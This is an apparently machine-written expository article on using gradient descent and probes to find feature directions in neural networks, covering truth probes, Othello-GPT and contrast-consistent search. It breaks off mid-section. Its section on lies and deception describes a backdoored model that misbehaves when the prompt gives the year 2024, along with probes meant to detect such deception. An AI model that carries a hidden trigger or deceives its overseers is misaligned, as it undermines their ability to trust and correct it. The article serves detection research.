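# Finding feature directions in neural networks by gradient descent, and whether the method scales from small networks to large ones

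## What a feature direction is and how gradient descent finds one

A feature direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal numbers that tracks a property a person can name, such as whether a sentence is true, whether a film review is favourable, or whether two inputs are equal. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have to search for these directions because developers don't put them there by hand. They design a training process, which produces a very large collection of unlabelled numbers. One common way to search is gradient descent, the same error-reducing procedure that trains the networks. Researchers developed much of the method on small networks and still disagree about how far it carries over to large ones.

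### Activation vectors, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights (the numbers that training adjusts), usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. The list that a layer computes for one position of the input is called an activation vector. An activation vector with $d$ numbers is also a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the activation space.

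Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with one vector per token. Each layer then has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, the MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

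$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP at layer $k$. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers read from and write to, and that does no processing itself.

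Neurons are the hidden units inside the MLP. Each one takes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, it is reasonable to inspect neurons one at a time. This reasoning doesn't apply to the entries of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single entry to mean anything, and a researcher has to search for the directions that do.

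### Reading, adding and removing

A feature direction can be written as a vector $v$ of length one. The projection of an activation vector $h$ on $v$ is the number $v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + \dots + v_dh_d$, which measures how far $h$ lies along $v$. Reading a feature means computing this number and checking that it rises and falls with the property the feature represents. Adding a feature means replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the network runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observing the effect on the output. Removing a feature means replacing $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)v$, so that the vector passed to later layers has no component along $v$.

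When a direction is removed at one layer of a deep network, a later layer can write it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore fitted a direction at layer 40 of a large model whose answers sometimes derailed, then projected it out at all 80 layers. This stopped most of the derailing, though nine derailed answers remained in one half of the experiment and five in the other. Removing a random direction changed the text of 42 of 50 answers in one half and 44 of 50 in the other, but the derailing continued. Without that control, the main result would be hard to interpret, since almost any interference changes some words.

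*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the formation of a representation, where a property can be read from the activations, and its use, where later computation depends on it. Reading a property along a direction supports only the first claim, because later computation may not use that direction. Intervening on the direction tests whether it does.

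### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The search for directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features as directions in activation space. There is decent reason to expect this, because a neuron's weighted sum is, up to scale, a projection onto a direction, so the next layer can detect a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* and add that linear operations account for the vast majority of a network's computation.

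In the strong version of the hypothesis, all features are directions. This version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. In the weak version, only some features need to be directions. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version is close to unfalsifiable, since a defender can always reply that the failed case was not among the "some". They want each claim to name its model, the location in the model, the feature and the data. These details matter because a direction found in one model on one dataset is evidence about only that model and dataset. For example, word vectors from a system called GloVe solved 75% of one set of analogy problems ("a is to b as c is to what?") by simple vector arithmetic, but less than 30% of a larger set.

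Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Each active feature then slightly changes the projections onto other features' directions, which is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

### Two separate uses of gradient descent

Gradient descent adjusts a set of quantities to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad their current values are. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to each quantity, changes them all slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats.

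Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss that measures failure at a task, such as predicting the next token. If the network comes to represent sentiment, it learns that feature during training. To search for the feature's direction afterwards, the researcher freezes the weights and adjusts only the entries of a new vector (plus, often, a constant) to reduce a loss that the researcher has chosen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared classifiers found this way to thermometers, and they blocked the gradient from reaching the network so that measuring it would not change it.

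A probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio also placed probes in a small image network before training it, and on handwritten digits the random first layers alone cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that even in a trained network, the probe and the network learn in separate steps, so a good probe does not show that the network uses what the probe found.

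The general recipe is short:

1. Run the frozen network on many inputs and record the activation vectors at a chosen layer and position.
2. Start with a trainable vector $w$, at zero or at random.
3. Compute the loss that expresses the desired property.
4. Move $w$ one step against the gradient, and repeat until the loss stops improving.
5. Rescale $w$ to length one and test it on inputs that played no part in the search.

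If the loss depends on the network's output, the gradient must pass back through the later layers to reach $w$, but their weights do not change.

The last step matters because a perfect score on the search data means less as networks get wider. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any 1,000 activation vectors into two groups, however they are labeled, barring exact coincidences. In two dimensions, that holds for at most three points. Some tests are also harder than others. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) fits five methods of finding a sentiment direction on activation vectors at the adjective in toy film reviews, and holds back the vectors at the verb for testing.

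### One step by hand

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and four inputs give the activation vectors in the table. Label 1 means the property is present. Neither coordinate alone separates the two labels, because on each one a vector with label 0 has a higher value than a vector with label 1.

| Activation vector $h$ | Label $y$ | $\hat{y} - y$ at the start | $(\hat{y} - y)\,h$ | Projection on the direction found |
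|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −1) | 1 | −0.5 | (−2.5, 0.5) | 3.4 |
| (−1, 4) | 1 | −0.5 | (0.5, −2) | 1.6 |
| (1, −4) | 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, −2) | −1.6 |
| (−5, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | (−2.5, 0.5) | −3.4 |

The classifier turns the score $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability $\hat{y} = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$. The logistic loss for one example is

$$L = -[\,y \log \hat{y} + (1 - y)\log(1 - \hat{y})\,]$$

which is near zero for a confident right answer and grows without limit for a confident wrong one. Its gradient with respect to $w$, as the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* gives it, is simply $(\hat{y} - y)h$: the error times the input.

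Gradient descent starts with $w = (0, 0)$ and $b = 0$, so every probability is 0.5 and the average loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. The fourth column adds up to (−4, −3), so the average gradient is (−1, −0.75). A step of size 1 against the gradient gives $w = (1, 0.75)$. The errors sum to zero, so $b$ stays at 0. Dividing $w$ by its length, 1.25, gives the direction $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. Both positive examples now have positive projections, both negative ones have negative projections, and the average loss has dropped to about 0.071.

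This first step points along the difference between the two class averages, (2, 1.5) and (−2, −1.5), as it always does when the classes are equal in size and $w$ starts at zero. The second step points in a different direction because the vectors (−1, 4) and (1, −4) are closer to the boundary, so their errors are larger and they contribute most to the gradient. This step takes $w$ to about (0.98, 0.98). Subtracting averages and minimising logistic loss can therefore give different directions, even when both separate the data perfectly.

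The logistic loss is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. A loss that runs through the later layers of a network is not guaranteed to be convex, so two searches from different starting points may end at different vectors.

### Four selection criteria

Changing the loss changes what counts as a good direction. Most of the work falls under four selection criteria.

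| Criterion | What lowers the loss | What the search assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The projection separates examples that people have labelled | The labels mark the intended property and not something that merely accompanies it |
| Logical consistency | The projection obeys a rule, for example that a statement and its negation get opposite truth values | Few other properties obey the same rule |
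| Effect on the output | Changing the activations along the direction changes the output as predicted | The prediction is right, and the change does not succeed by some route the network never normally takes |
| Sparse reconstruction | A few directions from a large dictionary add up to each activation vector | Activations really are sums of a few features, and sparse pieces are meaningful pieces |

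Distributed alignment search, which learns what part of an activation vector to exchange between two inputs, belongs to the third row, and sparse autoencoders belong to the fourth. With the first three criteria, a researcher starts from a concept and looks for its direction. With sparse reconstruction, the researcher gets the directions first and then has to work out what they represent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) identifies weaknesses in both approaches. Classifiers trained on labels pick up correlations, and sparsity may be a poor proxy for interpretability.

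### Why small networks came first

In a small network, researchers can sometimes know in advance what a search should find. Sharkey and colleagues describe tools that compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, so that anyone can compare the search's results with what is actually there. They liken small, well-studied networks to the fruit flies and mice of biology. Researchers can also examine every part of a small network. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers. They reported much less success with MLPs. Runs on small networks also take little enough compute that researchers can repeat them from different random starts to check whether a result was luck.

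These findings may not hold in larger networks. Elhage and colleagues fitted five features into two dimensions in a toy model, and wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. A residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The number of places to look also grows. A two-layer network reading ten tokens produces 20 residual-stream vectors, one per token after each layer, while an 80-layer model reading a thousand tokens produces 80,000. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that a single layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, provided that few are active at a time. Real models may use far less of this capacity, but we can't assume that they have only as many features as dimensions.

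A search that recovers the right direction in a network with a few units, or a few million weights, may not recover it in a model with billions, where nobody knows the right answer to check against. Barez and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. In large models, the relevant computation may be spread over many components. Complex behaviour also unfolds over many generated tokens, while most current methods for tracing a computation explain one token at a time. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) identifies a more basic problem, which is that the field has no coherent theory of when a mechanism found in one model should appear in another. The paper's own test of its proposals covered only models with 14 million to 410 million parameters.

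## Directions chosen to separate labelled examples

The most direct way to search for a feature direction is to label examples and train a linear probe to separate them. The probe is a classifier like the one in the worked example, and its weight vector serves as the direction. The researcher must first choose which layer and token to read and which examples to hold out, and these choices can change the result.

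### Where to read

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2, a family of language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To choose where to look, they used whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation vector at one layer and token with the one from another run. They ran the 13-billion-parameter model on a prompt ending with the statement that Toronto is in Canada, stored its vectors, and inserted them one at a time into a run on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto. Three groups of vectors pushed the answer from FALSE towards TRUE: those over the city's name, over the end of the statement, and right before the answer. They trained their probes at the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but has not yet given its answer.

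They read the vector at the full stop instead of the last word, because vectors at the last word sometimes cluster by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" group together whether or not they are true. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this effect in small models, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". AUC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing. Without the full stop, the average AUC was 0.534 before the first layer.

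Picking the best layer also inflates the score. Vicidomini scrambled the labels within 45 pairs and repeated the whole search over layers. The best layer still averaged 0.588 even though the scrambled labels had no real pattern to find, compared with 0.938 for the real labels.

Testing on held-out examples guards against some of this, but a random split puts the same sentence template in both the training and test sets. Marks and Tegmark trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%, then also tested on whole datasets with different topics and grammar. A direction that depends on the topic or template of its training data is much less likely to pass the second test.

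### Subtracting averages

Labels can also give a direction without gradient descent. The researcher subtracts the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

As in the worked example, logistic regression can turn away from this direction. Marks and Tegmark explain why that can be a mistake when the aim is to find a feature rather than only to classify. Suppose truth moves an activation vector from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds $c$ times (1, 1), where $c$ varies evenly between −3 and 3 for true and false statements alike. The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the truth direction. But the two classes overlap along it, because a false statement with $c = 3$ has a first coordinate of 2 and a true one with $c = -3$ has a first coordinate of −2.

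The unrelated feature cancels out along (1, −1), so every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores −1. Logistic regression converges to this direction, which classifies the examples better but describes less accurately how the network represents truth. To classify new examples of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark correct for the overlap by scoring each vector $x$ with $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. They still use $\theta$ as the feature direction.

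### What the probe learns by itself

A probe is trained, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if activation vectors preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

Their control tasks measure this. In the real task, the probe assigns each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. The network cannot have learned these random tags in training, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates the large transformers:

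| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good if judged only by their accuracy on the real task. Selectivity also complicated a comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes on the first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than those on the second, but 5.4 points less selective. They may have been more accurate only because the first layer makes words easier to recognise.

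*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't much resemble a language task, because it always gives "love" the same tag, though the word can be a noun or a verb. That seems right, and it makes the size of the gap between accuracy on the real task and the control task hard to interpret. But a probe that scores 92.8% on random tags is still a poor tool for studying the network.

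Researchers now design controls to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activation vectors from a chain of reasoning will work when patched. Vectors from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

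None of these controls can show that the network uses the information, because activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues note. Amnesic probing tests for use by removing the probe's direction and measuring how much the network's performance drops. A large drop is evidence of use, provided the removal did not damage other features. If performance does not drop, that is only weak evidence against use, because the network may hold a second copy of the information.

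### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT let researchers check a probe against a known answer. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 grid, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves such as A4, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. Removing a quarter of the game tree from the training data raised the error only to 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

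Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The linear probes never got below 20% error, compared with about 27% for probes on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which had a hidden layer, got down to 1.7%. To test whether the network used this information, they froze a non-linear probe and ran gradient descent on the activation vector until the probe's output matched a board with one disc changed. The network's predicted moves then matched the edited board, with 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that legal play can't reach. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

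A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network with different labels, marking each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the first layer read (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
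| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The difference arises because turns alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. A direction for "mine" corresponds to black on odd moves and white on even ones, so it can't represent black throughout the game. A linear probe can still learn which squares are empty. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified those correctly and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%, very close to the black-and-white probe's actual score.

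The new directions also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream at each layer, without gradient descent on the activations. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per case, about as good as the earlier method, and erasing a disc with the "empty" vector left 0.02. This is good evidence that the network uses these directions, but they don't account for all of its behaviour. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps by a simpler method that doesn't need every square.

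The finding also holds in other networks trained on Othello. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes with the same relative labels succeed even in a one-layer version. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. This extends the finding to more architectures, but not to other tasks.

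In the Othello work, whether researchers found a direction depended on how they labelled the squares. When a linear probe fails, either the network has no such direction or the researcher's categories differ from the network's. There are few sensible ways to label an Othello square, so Nanda and colleagues could find the right one. Nobody has a comparable list of candidate labels for a language model trained on the internet.

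### Truth in larger models

Marks and Tegmark used simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and found that the geometry of the models' representations changed with model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true statements separated cleanly from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion model, both kinds separated along the same direction. Probes also generalized better in the larger models. When trained only on number comparisons of both kinds, they labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion models.

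A direction that seems to represent truth might instead represent how probable the text is. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as those containing "not". For example, the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. The models therefore represent something relevant to truth beyond how probable the text is.

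They also added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as confident as for a true statement). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic-regression direction trained on cities scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. The difference of means from the non-factual text also scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, so a direction can change the model's answer without representing truth. This score was perhaps high because truth and probability are correlated in the Spanish statements used for testing.

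### Negation

Many truth probes fail when "not" is added to a statement. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler traced this failure to the way models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace, where true and false statements separate along one direction if they are affirmative and another if they are negated. They found this structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and a classifier built on it labelled simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy.

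Two differences of means are enough to see the structure. Let $t_A$ be the average true statement minus the average false one among affirmative sentences, and $t_N$ the same among negated ones. Then

$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A + t_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A - t_N)$$

so $t_A = t_G + t_P$ and $t_N = t_G - t_P$. The general part $t_G$ points towards truth in both kinds of sentence, while $t_P$ reverses when "not" appears. If the reversing part is large, a probe trained on affirmative sentences will get negated ones backwards. Vicidomini found exactly this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The affirmative direction had an AUC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, which is far worse than guessing. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

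The second direction seems less necessary in more capable models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements in six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes carried over in none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the newer 8-billion-parameter model did as well as the older 13-billion-parameter one. Bao and colleagues also counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, so a probe could pass while barely beating chance.

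Bao and colleagues ran their other tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on single statements also worked on question answering and on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though they worked less well on "or" for three topics. In one trivia test, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct. A probe classified about 80% of the answers as true, and 64% of those were correct. This improvement is useful, but the probe is far from a reliable lie detector. Bao and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the directions.

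### Lies and deception

A model's false statement may be a mistake rather than a lie, so a truth probe is only a first step towards catching lies. Barez and colleagues describe an encouraging case from 2024, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model with a planted backdoor. The model behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and misbehaved when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, attached the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the average activations for the two answers. This direction picked out the backdoor behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. They suggested that the activations for normal and backdoor behaviour lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the score is little evidence that this direction represents danger.

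In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on a model with 70 billion parameters to detect deception, including deception without a direct lie. A later evaluation by Kretschmar and colleagues showed that these probes can fail to generalise. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier truth and deception probes, including this one, on models such as Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had the models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. Because a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction to play a character, they also placed the true and false answers after the same instruction, and many probes failed this test.

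Three further tests separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, but the correct answer is written "(13)" and the wrong answer "[11]". A probe that has learned to detect compliance with the instruction will score the wrong answer higher. In another test, the false answer is more likely than the true one, and in the third, the model plays someone who privately believes the falsehood. Every earlier probe failed at least one test.

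von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflicted with the instructions, and it passed all three tests. All the probes were linear and differed mainly in their training data. As with Othello-GPT, changing the examples and labels did more than a more complicated probe was likely to do.

### Learning a feature from gradients

Labels can also define a direction in the space of a network's weights. Drechsel and Herbold, in *GRADIEND* (2026), start from gradients instead of activations. They hide a word in a sentence, for example a pronoun, and compute how every weight should change to make a given word more likely in the gap. They do this for the word that was really there and for one from the opposite class, such as "they" in place of "she". An encoder compresses each gradient $g$ into a single number $s$ that separates the two classes,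 and a decoder turns that number back into a change to the weights:

$$g \;\xrightarrow{\text{encoder}}\; s \;\xrightarrow{\text{decoder}}\; \Delta W, \qquad W' = W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

This change is permanent, whereas the effect of adding a vector to activations lasts for only one run. A large $\alpha$ can damage the model's general language ability, so the software tests several values and keeps the largest one that leaves that ability nearly intact.

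In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold used the method to find and reduce gender, racial and religious bias. Their follow-up, *The GRADIEND Python Package* (2026), describes software for the method. They trained a sentiment feature on BERT, a model with about a hundred million parameters, and left some positive and negative words out of the training data. The feature separated the training words clearly and the held-out words less well, so part of what it had learned was probably specific to individual words. They also compared many features in a multilingual version of BERT and found that the "Muslim" feature was associated with negative sentiment. They ran no null controls on these comparisons and treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

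## Directions chosen for logical consistency, without labels

Labels require someone who knows the right answers. People can label Othello boards and capital cities, but they may not know whether a model's long calculation is correct. Labels also record what people believe, but the researcher may want to know what the model has computed. The model's output doesn't reliably show this either. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to get high ratings from people may output errors the raters can't spot.

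In 2021, Christiano and colleagues named this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises it as a contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answers to questions that people can answer correctly, so labels for those questions can't separate them.

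Burns and colleagues therefore searched for a truth direction without using labels. They relied on the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, whichever of the two is true.

### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe with a loss that contains no labels:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, and the researcher doesn't need to know which.
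2. Run the frozen model on both and record the activation vectors $h^+$ and $h^-$ at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector.
4. Train a probe $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, to output the probability that each half of the pair is true.

The third step, normalisation, removes the most obvious difference between the two halves, their last word. Without this step, a probe could be perfectly consistent by outputting 1 for every "Yes" and 0 for every "No", which would mean answering "Yes" to every question.

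For one pair, with outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$, the loss is

$$L = \underbrace{[\,p^+ - (1 - p^-)\,]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the loss is 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a consistency term of zero, but its confidence term is 0.25, so its loss is five times as high. The confidence term alone is not enough, because a probe could bring it to zero by outputting 0 for both statements.

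To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of "Yes":

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,p^+ + (1 - p^-)\,]$$

In the example this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". But the loss is the same if $p^+$ and $p^-$ swap values. Outputs of 0.2 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.05, and the answer is then "No". The search therefore sorts the questions into two groups without showing which group is "Yes".

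Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell which group is true without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group where the probe puts these joined statements is then the false one, provided the model can evaluate "and". In practice, they scored both assignments on the test set and reported the better one. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting models' false statements, still includes CCS and uses training labels to choose which group is true. This choice takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it means the reported scores are not entirely label-free.

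### Results in the first six models

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, covering sentiment, topics, inference, story completion, reading questions and common sense. They left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the other five models. "Zero-shot" means taking the model's own answer without giving it examples, and calibration adjusts those answers so that both options come up equally often.

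| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

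CCS was four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own calibrated answers, even though it uses neither labels nor model outputs. The directions also carried over between tasks. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets.

However, chance is a misleading baseline here. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on three models and five datasets in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, and random directions averaged 63.9%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. Random directions score above chance because the better of two signs is chosen for each, and because the contrast pairs have already removed much of the irrelevant information.

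Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that UnifiedQA's activations can hold the right answer while its output is wrong. However, a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, which weakens the evidence because the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. CCS also lost accuracy, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when applied to the part of UnifiedQA that produces the output.

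The row for the top principal component is the hardest to reconcile with the theory behind CCS. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. Applied to the differences $h^+ - h^-$, it does not use the logical rule, yet it came within about one point of CCS.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later tested the two terms of the loss separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Accuracy was 81–100% with only the confidence term and 60–70% with only the consistency term. The confidence term rewards large projections, so it favours directions of high variance, much as PCA does. CCS seems to succeed mostly because truth is often the most prominent difference left between the two halves of a pair.

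### Any yes-or-no property reaches zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth has no special status under the CCS loss. Let $h(q)$ now stand for any yes-or-no property of a question $q$, written as 1 or 0, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Take the probe with $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. Then

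$$[\,h - (1 - (1 - h))\,]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0, \qquad \tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,h + 1 - (1 - h)\,] = h$$

The loss is zero, which is the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to every question is $h(q)$.

A further theorem covers probes whose outputs aren't exactly 0 or 1. The proof starts with any trained probe and any other way of answering the questions. Wherever the two disagree, it replaces both $p^+$ and $p^-$ with 1 minus their value, which reverses the probe's answer. The consistency term $(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2$ stays the same because only the sign of the expression being squared changes. The confidence term needs a small correction because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. With that correction, the altered probe has exactly the same loss as the trained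 one.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that gradient descent finds them or that a linear probe can express them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Restricting CCS to linear probes may rule out few of the unwanted properties in a wide network, because a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a small dataset. The property the search finds then depends on what is prominent in the activations.

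### Banana, Shed and Alice

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues planted prominent features in the prompts. They used T5-11B (11 billion parameters), a version of T5-11B tuned to follow instructions, and Chinchilla-70B (70 billion parameters). They ran each method from 50 random seeds.

In one experiment, each prompt contained a question about the sentiment of a film review and ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods' accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. PCA sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, so those values determined whether training on the same data with the same loss found a direction that tracked the correct answer or one that tracked the added word.

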